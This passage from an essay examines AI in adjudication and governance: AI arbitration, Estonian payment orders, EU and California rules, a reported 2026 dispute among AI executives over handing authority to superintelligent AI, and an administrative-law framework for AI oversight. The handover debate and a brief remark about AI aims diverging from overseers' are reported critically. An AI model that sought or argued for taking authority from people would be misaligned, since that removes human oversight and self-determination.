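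Judging is only partly like solving a crossword. As citizens, jurors may value arguing their way to a verdict, and a perfect verdict from a machine would not replace that. But unlike a crossword, a court's decision affects other people, and it would be wrong to keep a man in jail longer to give a judge meaningful work. Lenman's argument is a better reason for people to keep debating what the law should be than for them to decide every case under it.

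### An arbitrator that writes the first draft

Institutions have had to set their own limits while philosophers still disagree. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, and courts will usually enforce the result. According to the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system learned from earlier construction awards and from examples labelled by experts. It handles only two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

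According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties submit their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes in the summary. The system analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final version. The association stresses that the human always decides the case.

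How much the human decides will depend on how people respond to drafts. An arbitrator who opens the file finds a proposed sum already there, and experiments on anchoring suggest that considering a number pulls people's own answers towards it. The parties cannot easily check for this because they never see the draft award, so they cannot compare it with the final one to see whether the arbitrator changed anything.

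The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the same system and uses one side's submission to estimate how an arbitrator might decide a case. It may persuade some people to settle weak claims. But a company could also use it to find out which version of its argument gets the most favorable estimate before agreeing to let the system draft the award.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent, so there was little to judge it by in its first months. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association had already claimed the service could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That would save 40% to 50% of the time, but the association's own web page gives 20% to 25%.

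Other authorities are stricter. From 1 January 2027, a new California statute will forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, according to *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Arbitrators will also have to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. A Quebec court has annulled an award because the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to AI. Mayer Brown considers it an open question whether consent, a narrow type of case and human review will satisfy legislatures and courts that want a human decision.

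The phrase "any part" could be hard to apply. If an arbitrator reads a machine's analysis of the main issues and agrees with all of it, it may be unclear whether she has delegated part of the decision or just found the analysis convincing. The same question arises when a judge adopts a clerk's draft, which courts generally accept. One difference is that the judge can ask the clerk who wrote a paragraph why it is there.

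Federal law may also limit what California can do. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg that the act leaves unclear what should happen when parties have agreed to let a machine decide, and she doubts that courts would enforce an award no human had signed. David Horton, another law professor, thinks the act might override a complete state ban. An early case in which the losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute could have clarified the law, but a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

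A ban would seem to protect no one if two building firms knowingly chose a machine to divide a bill. However, the association hopes to move on to consumer and employment disputes, where consent often means very little. A worker may accept arbitration by signing a standard contract on her first day. If that contract also provided for an AI arbitrator, she would have agreed to it only in the sense that she agreed to the other standard terms.

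### Half of Estonia's civil cases

Estonia has never had a robot judge, though it is often said to have one. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls a 2019 article in *Wired* misleading and denies that such a project, or even the ambition for one, existed. The ministry did plan to automate a procedure for collecting debts. About half of the country's civil cases went through the department that handles this procedure, but most of them were simple.

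Estonia's payment order procedure, which covers claims for money of up to €8,000, was semi-automated by March 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). A creditor applies online, and the system generates a payment order from the information the parties supply. The order is as enforceable as a court judgment. People still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the debtor.

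A payment order is meant for a debt that nobody disputes. If the debtor objects, for example by saying that a builder did a bad job, the claim leaves the fast procedure, so the computer does not have to decide whether the work was bad. Debtors therefore do much of the sorting of routine cases from contested ones. This is sensible because the debtor usually has the most to lose if the claim is false.

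The arrangement depends on treating a debtor's silence as agreement. A debtor who has moved house may never see the order, and one who sees it may not understand it, so the human check on delivery is more important than it sounds. The Oxford institute also found that the official description of the procedure does not expressly state that the initial decision is semi-automatic. A debtor who knew this might look more carefully for a mistake.

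Villu Kõve, the Chief Justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, suggested a similar limit in 2020. He thought AI might settle some standard matters from beginning to end if they left no room for discretion and people handled disputes or appeals. The judiciary's plan for 2024–2030 goes further in one respect, since AI would eventually help draft decisions, especially in standardised cases, though judges would keep final responsibility.

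### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. So a member state may allow a computer to decide, provided its law protects the people affected.

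Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an official who glances at each result and approves it might appear to take the decision outside the article, even though the computer has done all the work. A rule that counted only meaningful review would be better, but someone would have to measure how meaningful the review was. One sign would be how often the official disagreed with the computer, and how often the official was right in those cases.

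The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages between 2025 and 2030. According to the Oxford institute, most AI for courts and criminal proceedings counts as high-risk and is subject to strict obligations, and some uses are forbidden. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the obligations for high-risk systems come later. According to an introductory passage of the Act, AI may support judges but should not replace them.

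In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of laws that bans employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). If an employer relies primarily, though not solely, on an automated system, a human must "corroborate" the result, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The employer must then notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data about the worker that it used. The bill also prohibits using such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

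This last provision shows how a manager's motives can still affect an automated decision. A manager who wants to get rid of union supporters could choose a system that treats certain meetings or messages as signs of disloyalty. The results would then reflect his hostility, even though the program has none. The requirement to corroborate them might not help, because he would be happy to confirm them. Telling the worker which data the employer used is more useful, since she has a reason to look for problems with the data.

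The same package protects doctors' freedom to use their professional judgement when an AI tool advises them. In medicine, at least, this conflicts with Moor's argument that some decisions should be impossible to override. The freedom is reasonable if doctors can recognise facts the tool misses, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Otherwise, patients may be harmed when doctors override good advice.

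### Why is it the routine cases?

These institutions mostly let computers handle routine cases and keep contested ones for people. The argument from objectivity implies the opposite. If hidden motives and emotions are the problem, computers should help most where people feel strongly, as they do about parole or asylum. Automating the collection of undisputed electricity bills saves time but removes little bias, because those cases stir little emotion.

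Institutions have good reasons to automate routine cases. These cases come closer to having what Moor called clear standards, so people can see whether the computer is making mistakes. A mistake over a small debt is also easier to correct than one that keeps a person in prison. And because there are far more routine cases, automating them saves more work. A court with a long backlog may care more about saving work than about objectivity.

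Posner gave another reason in his 2026 lecture, as reported by the University of Chicago. Judges belong to a complicated institution that would be hard to reproduce in a machine. They work within a hierarchy of courts, deal with courts in other places, and respond to political and social pressure. Some political pressure is legitimate, though a defender of computers might say courts should be rid of it. For example, judges who notice that a line of rulings is causing public outrage may explain themselves more fully.

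A less flattering explanation is that officials and judges decide what to automate, and they may prefer to keep the interesting and powerful parts of their work. If the objectivity argument is right, they could do this without noticing. A judge who sincerely believes that hard cases need human wisdom also benefits from that belief, as does a doctor who distrusts a diagnostic program. The belief may still be true, but the judge's interest in it is a reason to seek evidence from someone else.

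The pattern has important exceptions. A computer score ranks patients for about half of Britain's donated livers, and Louisiana uses TIGER to refuse parole hearings. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a computer program called Diella as a minister and promised that it would free public contracts from corruption. This was a simple form of the argument from objectivity, since a program gains nothing from a bribe. But an official who takes bribes knows his motive, even if the public doesn't. He could also write a contract's requirements so that only one company met them, and a program that applied them impartially would then award the contract to that company.

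The exceptions have different explanations. Someone has to rank the patients who need livers, and doctors at one hospital cannot easily compare their own patients with those elsewhere. In Albania, people had stopped trusting the existing officials. Louisiana's rule looks different, because the prisoners it affects had little power to resist it. Building firms can refuse an AI arbitrator, and Estonian debtors can object to a payment order, but Calvin Alexander could do neither. An institution may automate contested decisions because it has weighed the evidence about bias, or because the people affected cannot easily resist.

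Judges' private use of AI may matter more than any of these rules. Posner pointed to surveys in which a majority of American federal judges reported using AI tools in some way. He expects judges to rely on them increasingly, without always admitting it. If so, AI could influence many contested decisions without any legislature's approval, and the parties would have no chance to respond to the AI output the judge had seen. A rule requiring judges to disclose their use of AI would be easier to defend than a ban they could quietly ignore.

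### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies were divided over a larger version of the question, concerning superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Mills summarised their reasoning as a comparison with self-driving cars: once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational or even unethical.

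Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values.

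Anthropic's rivals had been arguing publicly for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called curing cancer "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant that people would lose all agency and control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

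Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he denied wanting people to surrender their free will and called the suggestion "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his statement. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the same argument applied to government by AI.

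He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also accused competitors of praising human agency while selling products that automated just as much. In his view, no single party should decide how far AI acts on its own. Governments, companies, individuals and society at large should each have a part, depending on the use.

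These executives all lead companies that compete for customers and political support, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will build. None of them publicly defended handing government to AI. But Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Axios that people concerned with AI safety very commonly expect such a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for cars and cancer drugs but less clear for judging. Deciding whether to release a prisoner is a task that a computer might do more accurately than a parole board, but it is also an exercise of the state's power over one person. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, as Amodei argues, a better record is not enough to justify giving that task to a computer. But the comparison with autocracy doesn't show that legislators may never delegate it. People cannot easily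 remove an autocrat, while a legislature that keeps its power to repeal the law can take back the limited power it gave a computer.

### Lessons from administrative law

Democracies have long given power to agencies that know more than the legislators who created them. An environmental agency, for example, may set limits on a chemical that few members of Congress understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the American law that controls such agencies to consider when AI should be used to govern AI, for example by setting the level of risk at which a company must test a new system. The problems are similar because an agency, like an AI, can have better information than its overseers and different aims.

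Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, and thinks people might keep some matters largely for themselves, such as the military use of autonomous systems. Telling a language model to rank defendants by their chance of missing court would count as an intelligible principle, but telling it to "reach a just sentence" hardly would, because people disagree about what that requires.

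Agencies must also consider the evidence before them and give reasons. A court may not be able to tell whether an agency has chosen the right limit for a chemical, but it can tell whether the agency ignored a study. The reasons must be the agency's true ones, not a justification it invented afterwards. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining what happens inside AI systems, or for monitoring the reasoning they write out, will eventually give people a better guarantee that the stated reasons are the true ones than they get from human officials. Until then, a court would have to treat a model's opinion as an argument to assess, not as a record of how the model decided.

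Overseers may also want to keep the power to decide what the principle means. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer, because it thought deference gave agencies too much freedom. By analogy, a machine that applied a sentencing law should not make the final decision about what the law means.

Administrative law also gives people a chance to be heard. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, and when it decides an individual case it must respect the rights of the person concerned. Caputo argues that this makes decisions better as well as more legitimate, because the people affected often know things the agency does not.

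Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the comparison has limits. Officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for abusing their power, but these penalties can't deter a computer. Still, his requirements show more exactly what was wrong with Louisiana's rule. The legislature gave clear instructions, and everyone could see the reason for a refusal. But the score left out what Alexander had done to reform himself, and the rule prevented him from telling the board about it.
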